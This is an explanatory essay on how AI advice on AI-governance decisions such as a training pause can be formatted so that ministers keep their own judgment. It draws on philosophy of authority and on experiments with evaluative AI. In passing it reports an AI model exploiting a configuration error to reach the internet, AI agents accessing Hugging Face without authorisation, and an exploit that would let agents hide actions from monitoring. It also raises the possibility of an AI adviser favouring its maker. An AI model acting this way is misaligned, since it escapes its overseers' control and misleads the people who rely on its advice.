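# How AI advice on AI governance can be presented so that people keep the judgment

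## AI governance decisions and why advice on them is hard to check

AI governance is the laws, company policies, standards and agreements that guide how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Governments make some governance decisions, and the companies that build AI systems make many of the others. People in both, including some heads of government, now ask AI systems for advice before they decide.

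AI advice on these decisions can come in several formats. A chatbot can recommend one course of action, set out several, list the questions on which the choice depends, argue opposing cases, or respond with questions of its own. Format is separate from content and quality, since the same analysis can be presented as a one-line verdict or a table of options. It affects how much of the judging the person still does and how easily they fall into deference, which means adopting an adviser's conclusion because the adviser holds it. Almost no experiments have tested these formats on AI governance decisions. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, intelligence analysis, foreign policy and laboratory tasks, and how far it applies to AI governance is debatable.

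Events from the autumn of 2026 show the kind of decision AI governance involves. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The White House chose a voluntary accord with leading technology companies, signed on 29 September. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits from 2028, while bills in Congress that would mandate audits have yet to become law, according to Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

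### The four parts of advice

Any advice on such a decision has four parts, whether or not the adviser spells them out:

- Claims of fact and forecasts: what AI agents have done so far, how likely they are to do something worse, what a pause in training would cost.
- The set of options: the courses of action that the adviser compares.
- Value premises: judgments about what matters, and how much, such as how many months of delayed medical research would be a fair price for a lower risk of catastrophe.
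- The conclusion: the option that comes out best on those facts and by those values.

A recommendation, or verdict, names one course of action without showing the facts, options and values behind it. A minister who hears "require outside audits" cannot tell whether the adviser thinks a pause would fail, thinks it would work but have too many drawbacks, or never considered one.

Public arguments about AI also tend to mix claims of fact, forecasts and value judgments. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced in an essay that the first stage of training its next model would be delayed by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that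 authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that he believed it possible to build AI safely. "Infeasible" is a claim of fact about what companies and states could agree on and enforce. His belief that AI can be built safely is a forecast. His point about authoritarian states is a value premise, but it also depends on an unstated forecast of who would build AI first if Anthropic and its American rivals stopped.

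The set of options also matters. Amodei rejects a pause, but he wants the law to block the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. That is close to a pause for a company that has reached the threshold. Someone could agree with all his facts and values and still describe his policy differently.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the CEO's essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A reader who knows only that one man wants a slowdown and the other a ban cannot tell why they disagree. They may disagree about the odds of losing control, how bad it would be for China to lead, or whether anyone could enforce a ban. Each disagreement calls for a different kind of evidence, which the two positions alone don't include.

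Advisers can provide facts and options while leaving the values and the conclusion to the people they advise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) made no policy recommendations in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment for governments to which over 100 experts contributed. They leave open what level of risk is acceptable, and add that no established mechanism exists for validating the decisions developers make about it before releasing a model. A government that relies on the report has a large share of the facts and a survey of current practices from which to draw options, but it must still supply the values and reach the conclusion itself.

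### Why the advice resists checking

No demonstration can settle whether OpenAI was right to pause in September, whereas people can check advice about chess or code by trying the alternative. Someone who doubts a chess program's move can take it back and play another. The rules and the aim are fixed, a game ends within hours, and anyone can replay the same position a thousand times. Code is nearly as easy to check, because a programmer can run the rejected version beside the accepted one and compare them. Faults can still go unnoticed in code for a long time. While testing its defences during the pause, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the root cause in the source code months earlier without knowing that it affected security, and had released no new version. But once somebody suspects such a flaw, a demonstration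 can settle whether it exists.

Advice on AI governance is hard to check mainly because whoever chooses a policy sees its results but never sees what the alternatives would have led to. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, examines whether an outside observer can still work out, in the long run, whether a government or its adviser is better informed. The government chooses repeatedly between options while the adviser, for instance the opposition, says what it would have chosen. The observer sees the choices, the advice, and the results of the options taken.

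If both sides honestly back what they think best, the answer can be no, as a small example shows. A safe policy is worth 2. A risky one is worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so it is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above one half. Over many rounds, the observer sees both sides favour the safe policy a third of the time. In another third of the rounds, both favour the risky policy, which succeeds four times in five. In the remaining third, the government chooses the safe policy while the adviser recommends the risky one.

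Two situations could produce exactly this record. In the first, the adviser knows more than the government. The risky policy would have succeeded four times in five in the rounds where they disagreed, for an average of 2.6, and the government was wrong to choose a sure 2 instead. In the second, the government knows more. The risky policy would have succeeded only two times in five in those rounds, for an average of 1.8, and the government was right to be cautious. The record can't be used to tell which situation is the real one, because nobody tried the risky policy in the rounds of disagreement.

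Babichenko does find one setting in which an observer can tell whether the government or its adviser is better informed. If both want the observer to pick them, and both commit to an option at the same moment, a suitable scoring rule will identify the better informed one. But with two options, no such rule can guarantee more than half the welfare that the best decisions would have brought, because a government that wants to pass the test does not always choose what is best for the country. When one side speaks after the other, as oppositions usually do, no scoring rule works in general.

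Researchers on AI governance face the same problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) models how AI testing would work under different rules on keeping the tests private. Nobody can observe the real ecosystem under rules that no one adopted, so the evidence that the model is valid comes from exploring its behaviour and comparing it with other models.

Results also come late. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of how well AI systems predict the success of business ventures, lists delayed feedback and the lack of an objectively correct answer at the time of choice among the defining features of strategic judgment. In AI policy, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Illinois will have no audits to learn from until 2028,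 and those audits will examine different models from the ones that prompted the law.

Pooling many cases would help make up for late results, but there are few cases, and they differ. OpenAI's pause followed a security incident and ended within weeks. Anthropic's delay, by Amodei's account, followed no particular incident and covered one model. Neither resembles a government order that halts a whole industry for half a year. More generally, Babichenko argues that it is often unclear which past problems, or which other countries, are comparable enough to learn from.

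Advice on some other policies is easier to check. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested four AI models on what 40 past policies had done, using effects measured in peer-reviewed studies. Over 8,000 trials the models were right 79.6% of the time, and 69.3% of the time on the harder questions, which asked whether something rose, fell or stayed the same. All four models are now old, so newer ones may score differently. The answers could be scored because researchers had measured each effect with a randomised trial or a careful statistical comparison, whereas there is nothing to compare a national training pause with. Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy only to 80.5%, because the models tended to give the same wrong answer each time. Asking a chatbot twice is therefore a weak check on its advice, even where a right answer exists.

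Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and that the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood. Even specialists with access depend on what the company tells them. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found, among other weaknesses, an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. A minister has much less access to the facts than they do. If the minister's adviser is an AI system, its maker may be one of the companies whose AI training the minister is considering stopping.

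### The pause decision

An invented case, the pause decision, has these difficulties in a form small enough to work through. AI agents have broken into computer systems outside the company that runs them. (In July 2026 a large number of AI agents did access Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, without authorisation.) A minister has 30 days to choose between three options:

- Pause: the government halts training of the most capable models for six months.
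- Audit: training continues, and outside auditors with legal powers inspect the companies.
- Pledge: training continues, and the companies make voluntary promises about safety.

In this example with made-up numbers, p is the chance of a disaster if training continues. The disaster would cause a loss of 100 units, on any scale that measures harm and lost benefit together. Pausing training would cause a loss of 10 units and halve p. The value of p and the halving are forecasts, but the 10 and the 100 depend on value judgments, because somebody had to decide how to measure lost lives and lost growth in the same unit. Which option has the lower expected loss depends on p, which nobody in the example knows.

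The other two options have no agreed effect on p, as in real life. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Audits and pledges also overlap. Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, so the difference is whether anyone can compel them to do it. The minister's list also leaves out government review. A bill by the congressmen Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have a government agency review powerful models before release, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes.

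Suppose that the minister orders the pause and no disaster follows. If p was 10 per cent, the chance of avoiding a disaster was 95 per cent with the pause and 90 per cent without it, so the outcome is almost no evidence of whether the pause helped. A disaster would be nearly as hard to interpret, because the minister could answer that it would have been twice as likely without the pause, and nobody could show otherwise.

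### The formats

A minister who can't check AI advice against results can only examine its parts beforehand, and some formats show more of those parts than others.

| Format | What it gives | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation (verdict) | One course of action: "choose audit" | Accepting or rejecting it |
| Evidence without a recommendation (evaluative AI) | Evidence for and against each option | Weighing the evidence and choosing |
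| Options paper | Several courses of action with their consequences | Choosing, and noticing what is missing from the list |
| Map of cruxes | The questions whose answers would change the choice, such as the size of p | Answering them |
| Statement of value premises | The judgments about what matters on which a conclusion rests | Accepting or replacing them |
| Conditional advice | "If this holds, do that", often with signposts, events named in advance that show when a plan should change | Judging whether the condition holds |
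| Structured analytic technique | A step-by-step method from intelligence analysis for making reasoning explicit | Working through the steps and judging the result |
| Opposing cases (multiple advocacy) | Arguments for rival options, under a neutral manager | Deciding between them |
| Questions | Questions about the person's aims and assumptions | The answers and the conclusion |

An adviser can combine them, for example by attaching cruxes and value premises to a recommendation.

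The format of advice also affects what people can check afterwards. In Babichenko's model, the observer struggles partly because they see only which option each side backed. If both sides must also forecast what will follow from the option the government takes, the observer can learn over many rounds who knows more by comparing the size of their errors. For example, adding "If you choose audit, expect the auditors to report at least two serious breaches by June" to the advice "Choose audit" gives the minister a forecast to score in June, even though the pause never happened.

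## What it means for people to keep the judgment

A minister who scores an adviser's forecasts learns how far to trust the adviser, but she must still decide how much of the decision to hand over. People who want to keep "human judgment" in AI governance can mean three different things by it:

- Formal authority: a person has the power to decide, and nothing takes effect until that person approves it.
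- Weighing the reasons: a person considers the grounds for and against the options, and chooses because of them.
- Strategic understanding: a person has a working model of the situation that is good enough to explain the choice, foresee what would change it, and handle a new case without help.

A person can have one of these without the others. A retired official may understand AI policy better than anyone in government but have no power over it.

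### Three ministers

Suppose that three ministers each get AI advice on a long series of yes-or-no questions, and that the advice is right nine times in ten. (Real ministers would not know the figure.)

Minister Adams has formal authority, but she signs every recommendation without reading or weighing the reasons. She could do this with no strategic understanding, and she may still feel well informed. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) call this "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment" in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that a search engine returns documents for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer that hides the variety of its sources. They also make the contested claim that language models only continue patterns in text and form no beliefs, but Adams can skip weighing the reasons whether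 or not that is true.

Minister Brown wants to look independent, so he draws lots and overrules one recommendation in five. Of every 100 recommendations, 90 are right and 10 are wrong. He keeps 72 of the right ones and corrects 2 of the wrong ones, so his decisions are right 74 per cent of the time. He uses his formal authority more visibly than Adams does, but he weighs the reasons just as little. How often officials reject AI advice is therefore a poor measure of how much judging they do.

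Minister Clark signs the same documents as Adams, but she first checks the AI's reasons against other evidence, and has so far found them good enough to follow. She may still lack strategic understanding. Suppose the AI recommends audits because a pause would drive training abroad. Clark can check that argument and find it sound without noticing that the list of options left out government review. And if the companies volunteer to stop training for three months on a day when the AI is unavailable, she may not be able to work out whether the offer changes the answer, as someone with strategic understanding could.

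### When to follow an authority

Adams has a possible defence. She may have good grounds to think that the AI chooses better than she does, and that her own reading would only add mistakes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential theory of when it is reasonable to obey someone else. He called it the service conception, because an authority is legitimate only if it serves reasons that people already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

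- Normal justification: people act better on the reasons that apply to them if they follow the authority than if they don't.
- Independence: on this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better spouses than people choose for themselves, and most people would still want to choose.
- Dependence: the authority's commands come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the people under it.

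If an authority meets these conditions, its command gives people a reason to obey and also a reason not to act on the considerations against obeying. When a police officer sends drivers on a detour, they should take it even if they think the direct road would be quicker.

Raz wrote his conditions for commands from someone with a right to rule, which a chatbot doesn't have. They are still a fair test when a minister treats "choose audit" as settling the matter, because she is then treating the advice as a command. An AI system that favours the company that made it would fail the dependence condition. The normal justification condition depends on whether the minister does better by following the AI, and she needs some way to find out.

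Raz revisited the theory in *The Problem of Authority* and wrote that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby points to other passages where Raz seems not to require this, and argues that he has to choose between the two positions. If the requirement holds, people who obey are still acting on their own judgment, because they have judged the authority worth obeying. Without it, an authority could be legitimate over people who have no way of telling that it is.

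Raz's requirement is hard to meet in AI governance, because a minister can't check whether an AI system is a better judge of training pauses than she is. If the requirement holds, she shouldn't treat the AI's verdict as settling the matter. Adams's defence is stronger for tasks such as finding flaws in code, where someone can check the AI's past results.

### Should an authority's belief replace one's own reasons?

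Before choosing, a minister needs beliefs about the facts, such as how likely a disaster is if training continues. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) applies Raz's theory to belief. In Zagzebski's view, when a person takes someone as an authority, the authority's belief replaces the person's other reasons on that question instead of adding to them. A patient who accepts a cardiologist as an authority on her heart shouldn't average the diagnosis with her own hunch.

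Zagzebski gives two ways to justify taking a belief on someone's authority. A person may judge conscientiously that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Or she may judge that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive her own later reflection than one she works out herself. Zagzebski sees no conflict between this and intellectual autonomy, because the person's own reflection leads her to the authority.

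The main argument for replacement is about track records. Suppose an adviser is right on nine yes-or-no questions in ten, a minister is right on six in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a hundred questions they will disagree on 42, on average, and the adviser will be right in 36 of those disagreements and the minister in 6. If the minister sometimes overrules the adviser, she will usually be swapping a right answer for a wrong one.

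The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that replacement leaves people defenceless against bad advice. Suppose an AI adviser recommends cutting every hospital off from the internet tonight. If its judgment replaces all the minister's other reasons, her knowledge that patients would die no longer counts against the recommendation. *Preemptive Authority*, a paper on "outrageous expert judgments", sets out the same difficulty, that a layperson has no grounds to dispute an expert's judgment if that judgment is the only relevant reason. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey later added the case of experts who prey on the people who trust them.

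Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers, whose judgment is one reason among others, though it may be a strong one. In response, *Expertise and Authority* (2019) proposes a version of epistemic authority meant to avoid her criticisms.

The disagreement is over whether people can tell when the expert is wrong. The minister in the example is right in only one disagreement out of seven, so she gains by overruling the adviser only if she can pick out cases in which she is right more than half the time. An outrageous recommendation may be such a case. Another is a recommendation the adviser made without a relevant fact that she knows. A vague feeling that the adviser is wrong probably isn't enough.

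Following an authority in belief also differs from following one in action. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren accepts that an authority's belief pre-empts other reasons but argues that Zagzebski overlooks differences between belief and action. A minister could accept an AI's estimate of the chance of a disaster and still decide for herself between a pause and audits, because that choice also depends on value judgments.

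### Deferring to AI systems

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether people should let an AI system's output replace their own reasons. He thinks some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities, because what matters is that they are reliable and know more than the user, and not whether they have beliefs. But he argues that the usual objections to replacement are stronger for AI than for human experts:

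- People may think an AI with a good record is infallible, and assume that it has already considered everything they know.
- A human expert's contradictions and hesitations can warn people that something is wrong. Lange thinks AI systems lack such signs, so people may go on trusting a biased one.
- Many AI systems return an answer without reasons. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for such an answer has nothing to put in its place.

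The last two points apply better to image-reading software than to current chatbots, which can give reasons and express doubt. But the reasons a chatbot gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

Lange proposes that people should treat AI output as a contribution to their own reasons. They should defer to a recognised authority by default, but withhold deference if any of four conditions holds. All four could hold in the pause decision:

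- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI. Nobody has validated one on national training pauses.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors, such as a tendency to favour the AI's maker.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider, such as a confidential offer from another government to pause at the same time.

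Lange's rule is closer to replacement than his description suggests, because the user defers whenever none of the four conditions holds. It differs from replacement in that the user has to watch for those conditions and must know enough about the subject to notice them. Lange accepts that few current AI systems would qualify as authorities. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have been clinically validated and doctors have a way to question odd results.

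### The argument for keeping judgment human

The argument that people should keep the judgment has four premises: the public should set the values behind public decisions, people can catch some of an AI's errors, those who hold power must answer for it, and someone must understand the situation in case the AI fails.

The premise about values is the hardest to dismiss. The choice between a pause and audits depends partly on values, which better forecasts can't settle. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that sound outcomes can't fully explain why democratic decisions have authority.

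The strongest objection is that an AI might know better about values too. Zagzebski defends authority on moral as well as factual matters. Her critic John Cottingham worries that moral authorities are products of their own time, and she replies that people can still recognise the wisdom of Socrates or the Buddha. An AI that had read every survey might also estimate what the public wants better than a minister could. But a government that could predict an election perfectly would still have to hold it. That supports formal authority for voters and the people they elect, though it doesn't show that a minister must work through the forecasts herself.

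One objection to the premise about errors is that people should simply follow a better-informed adviser. The track-record argument and some evidence support this objection. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and that AI systems can diagnose better than many doctors. He adds that a fault in an algorithm, once found, is often easier to correct than a fault in a person.

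In medicine, later tests can show whether the AI or the doctor was right. Training pauses have no comparable record, so the objection loses its main support. But there is also no evidence that the minister catches more errors than she introduces. The premise is most convincing when she has information that the AI lacks. Experiments on over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, can test whether people recognise those cases in practice.

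The premise about answerability is that parliament can question a minister and voters can remove her, while an AI system has no office to lose. The objection is that a minister can be answerable in this sense just by signing the decision. Minister Adams can resign over a bad decision that she never thought about. Worse, her signature may protect the company whose AI really made the choice. This is a strong objection to relying on formal authority alone. But if answering for a decision includes explaining it, the minister must at least have weighed the reasons, because "the AI recommended it" would not explain to parliament why she chose audits over a pause.

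The premise about the adviser's failure rests on Lange's warning that specialists who always defer may lose the skill to check AI recommendations or to cope when the AI meets a situation outside its training. He thinks people would keep more skill if they had to watch for his four conditions, but he offers no empirical test of this.

Somebody in government needs to understand AI well enough to act without AI advice when the AI systems themselves may be at fault, though it could be a team of officials rather than the minister. Societies already depend on expertise that ministers lack. A health minister can't run a vaccine trial, and nobody thinks she should learn. But in AI governance, the event that calls for a decision may also be a reason to distrust the adviser. A second AI system from another company might be a cheaper backup than years of training for officials, and it would work for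 ordinary breakdowns. It would work less well if AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, because other models built in similar ways may share the fault.

The four premises support different conclusions. Those about values and answerability require that people hold power and can explain how they use it. Those about errors and the adviser's failure depend on people having certain skills, which evidence could show they lack.

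### Leaving some questions until later

Some questions may not need a human answer yet. *Which questions can’t we punt?*, an essay on AI strategy research, starts from the idea that AI will eventually make such research far more plentiful. Work done now could then be worth very little, unless it helps with decisions made before then. The essay recommends that researchers focus on the period before their research capacity is 100 times greater than today. Its guess is that this period will last five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

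The work the essay suggests postponing includes legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI and detailed plans for dividing up galaxies. Questions that can't wait include how AI will affect checks and balances in society, whether early AI systems could seek power, and which early choices would be hard to reverse. Even for a question that can wait, the essay recommends a low-effort first attempt, partly in case postponing it is a mistake.

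Postponing a question is different from deferring to an AI because it leaves the answer open. But it may only delay the problem, since people will still have to decide whether to believe what the extra capacity produces when it arrives. The essay mentions the risk that early AI systems will bury researchers in "convincing-seeming slop". People who had worked through some easier questions themselves would be better able to recognise it.

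The proposal also doesn't help the minister decide on the pause, because she has only 30 days. At most, it helps her choose what to settle now. She could decide on a six-month pause and leave open how a permanent treaty on AI training should work, as long as the pause doesn't commit her to one.

### What administrative law offers

Governments already hand decisions to experts whom they can't fully check, such as those at environmental and drug regulators. Caputo uses American administrative law, which governs such agencies, as a guide to delegating AI governance to AI systems because the two kinds of delegation raise similar problems. Agencies know more about their subjects than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review them, and their aims can drift from their public purpose, for example when an industry gains influence over its regulator.

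American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and to be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. "Propose a threshold for audits that covers any model able to break into secure networks" would give an AI adviser such a principle, while "decide what to do about AI" would not. Caputo suggests that critical risk thresholds and the use of autonomous AI in the military may be too important to delegate without close human instruction and oversight. The choice between a pause, audits and pledges seems to belong in the same category.

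Courts also review how agencies decide. Judges may be unable to tell whether a technical decision is correct, but they can check that the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record of evidence. The agency must give its actual reasons, not a justification made up afterwards. Agencies must also notify the public of proposed rules and take comments, which can bring in local knowledge the experts lack. Caputo would require AI systems to meet similar standards. A minister who applied these standards to AI advice would do more than Adams, who reads nothing, and would need less time than Clark.

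How far to trust experts is still disputed in administrative law. From 1984, under the *Chevron* case, courts deferred to agencies' interpretations of the laws that created them. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended this practice because, according to Caputo, it gave agencies too much autonomy and too little oversight.

Caputo considers three decisions that AI companies face. An AI could propose the threshold at which a model needs a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. An AI could also decide where to send red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, if it explained its choices and people approved any large shift. For rules on who gets access to computing power, he draws on the procedures that protect people who depend on public benefits.

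He calls his analysis preliminary and says that administrative law often doesn't fit the problems of AI governance. One mismatch concerns the requirement to give reasons. When an agency invents a justification after making a decision, its staff and documents may reveal this. An AI can write a plausible justification for any verdict in seconds, so it can more easily satisfy the requirement dishonestly or by accident.

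Caputo is more optimistic. He thinks people could learn more about an AI's real reasons than courts ever learn about an agency's, both through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and by monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But Bengio and colleagues note that the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood, so a minister can't count on this yet. She can check the advice against the record, as a judge would. If the companies have submitted evidence that a pause would delay a cancer drug, she can see whether the AI's advice addresses it.

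## Recommendations, and evidence given without a recommendation

A minister who checks an AI's reasons against the record has usually read its recommendation first, so she reads the evidence already knowing what the AI concluded from it. Several research groups have tested whether people judge better when software gives them evidence without a recommendation. The results are mixed, and they come from tasks such as pricing houses and estimating people's incomes, where researchers can score the answers.

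### How a recommendation affects its reader

Psychologists have described several ways in which a recommendation can distort a person's judgment:

- Anchoring: people give too much weight to what they learn first, and adjust too little when later evidence points elsewhere.
- Automation bias: people assume that an answer is right because a machine produced it.
- Fixation: people look for evidence about one hypothesis and neglect the others. A minister who hears "choose audit" may spend her 30 days asking whether audits would work, and never think of government review.

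All three encourage over-reliance. Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect, leading people to reject machine advice they would have accepted from a person.

A recommendation can also change the question people are trying to answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) gives the example of a doctor making a diagnosis. Working alone, she asks which disease would explain the patient's symptoms. If software gives her a diagnosis, she also has to ask why it did so and whether its reasoning is sound. The minister's question can change in the same way, from "Is a pause better than audits?" to "Is this AI reliable?"

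An AI has no track record on national training pauses, so she would be replacing a question she can partly answer with one she can't.

### Miller's argument for evaluative AI

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always says what he thinks is the right decision, even when he isn't confident, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you propose to do and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. He thinks most decision support behaves like Bluster and should behave more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

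His argument has four premises:

1. People are bad at telling when to trust a recommendation. They ignore good ones and follow bad ones.
2. Explanations do little to solve this. Many people don't engage with them, and most explanations only argue for the answer the machine has already chosen.
3. Good decision-makers use intuition to find a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each.
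4. A recommendation disrupts this process, because the machine chooses which option people examine.

He concludes that software should help people narrow the options and then give evidence for and against any they want to examine. In his example, a doctor diagnoses a skin lesion using a system that highlights three likely conditions out of seven. If the doctor selects one, the system lists the signs that support it, such as the lesion's location and colour, and those that count against it, such as the lesion's asymmetric shape.

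The premise about good decision-makers rests largely on studies of experts. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. But anaesthetists see many patients, while a minister may decide on an AI training pause once in her life, so her first idea may not be very useful.

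The conclusion also goes further than the premises require. Software could give a recommendation with the best evidence against it, or withhold the recommendation until the person had examined the options.

Miller accepts that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that evaluative AI will probably take more effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. The pause decision fits that description. But he compares five kinds of decision support and finds that none helps people work out how much those affected would care about each outcome. Evaluative AI could give the minister evidence on how far a pause would delay medical research, but she would still have to decide how much the delay matters.

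### Two tests with different results

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price, also without the prediction.

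The evidence was a number for each fact, which Le and colleagues calculated from past sales:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact | hypothesis) / P(fact | any other hypothesis)]

Suppose 60 per cent of high-priced houses are well built, compared with 15 per cent of other houses. Good construction is then four times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight is log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of "high". A fact equally common in both groups has a weight of 0, and a fact rarer among high-priced houses has a negative weight, so it counts against "high".

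| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and what turned out to be true. People who saw the evidence on all three prices had the best scores and took no longer than the others. They were much less likely to share the AI's mistakes than people who saw its prediction, but slightly more likely to reject its correct answers.

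But Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any format that makes people follow the AI less. People who saw all the evidence departed from the AI more often than people who saw the prediction, by 7 percentage points when the AI was right and 21 points when it was wrong. If those rates held for a better AI, showing the prediction would lead to more right answers than showing the evidence once the AI was right more than about three-quarters of the time. That threshold would be lower if some people who rejected a wrong prediction then chose another wrong price.

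Leaving out the recommendation also didn't remove the AI's influence. The AI's prediction was the price with the most evidence in total, so participants could work it out by comparing the evidence for the three prices. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and participants followed it. An adviser who selects the evidence can therefore steer a decision without recommending anything.

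Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from the framework. He randomly assigned 375 people in Germany to five groups, gave them 20 facts about each of four individuals, and asked how likely each individual was to earn more than the median income. The evaluative AI group could click one button for evidence that the income was above the median and another for evidence that it wasn't.

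Average Brier scores were 0.173 with only a recommendation, 0.185 with all the evidence on display, 0.200 with no AI, 0.201 with a recommendation and evidence, and 0.230 with the buttons. Always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25. The differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the buttons made people's estimates worse. With only four estimates per person, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

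In the evaluative AI group, 63 per cent opened both sides of the evidence in every round, so many people did not use the tool fully. When asked afterwards how they had decided, people without AI mentioned about three of the individual's characteristics on average, and people with the buttons mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that people with AI may have left some of the thinking to it. If so, this happened even when the AI gave no recommendation.

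The results may differ because of the experiments' designs. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. Le and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their experiment can't show whether the evidence was better than no help. Both experiments used members of the public on small tasks, whereas Miller proposed evaluative AI for accountable people making important decisions. The method is also harder to apply to the pause decision, because Le and colleagues calculated the weights from data on nearly 2,000 houses and nobody has a dataset that large on training pauses. A chatbot would have to write the evidence in prose and judge its strength itself.

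### How much evidence people require

Two people can make the same number of mistakes but different kinds of mistake. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, measures this with two numbers. Let H be the hit rate, the share of real cases a person correctly identifies, and F the false alarm rate, the share of other cases the person wrongly flags. Z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1.

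- Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F). It measures how well a person tells real cases from others.
- Criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]. It measures how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. A positive c means caution about saying yes, and a negative c means readiness to say it.

Suppose two inspectors each examine 200 AI models, of which 100 are dangerous. Inspector Davis halts 69 of the dangerous models and 31 of the safe ones. Z(69%) is about 0.5 and Z(31%) is about −0.5, so her d′ is 1 and her c is 0. Inspector Evans halts 50 of the dangerous models and 16 of the safe ones, so his d′ is 1 and his c is 0.5. They are equally good at telling dangerous models from safe ones, and their accuracy is close, at 69 and 67 per cent. But Evans lets 50 dangerous models through, while Davis lets through only 31.

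Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare five designs with 290 people in Britain. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI's answers were right 70 per cent of the time. One group had no AI, and the other four had the following:

| What participants got | Change in c compared with no AI |
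|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence and tools, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the five groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias". People given evidence without a recommendation took the longest, about 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for those given only a recommendation.

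The contrast between the designs is less sharp than "significant" and "not significant" suggest, because each estimate has a standard error of 0.06 and the data don't clearly separate −0.09 from −0.19. The best-supported finding is that a recommendation with an explanation lowered the threshold most. Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task were just as prone to the shift, but their participants were members of the public, so this is weak evidence about specialists or officials.

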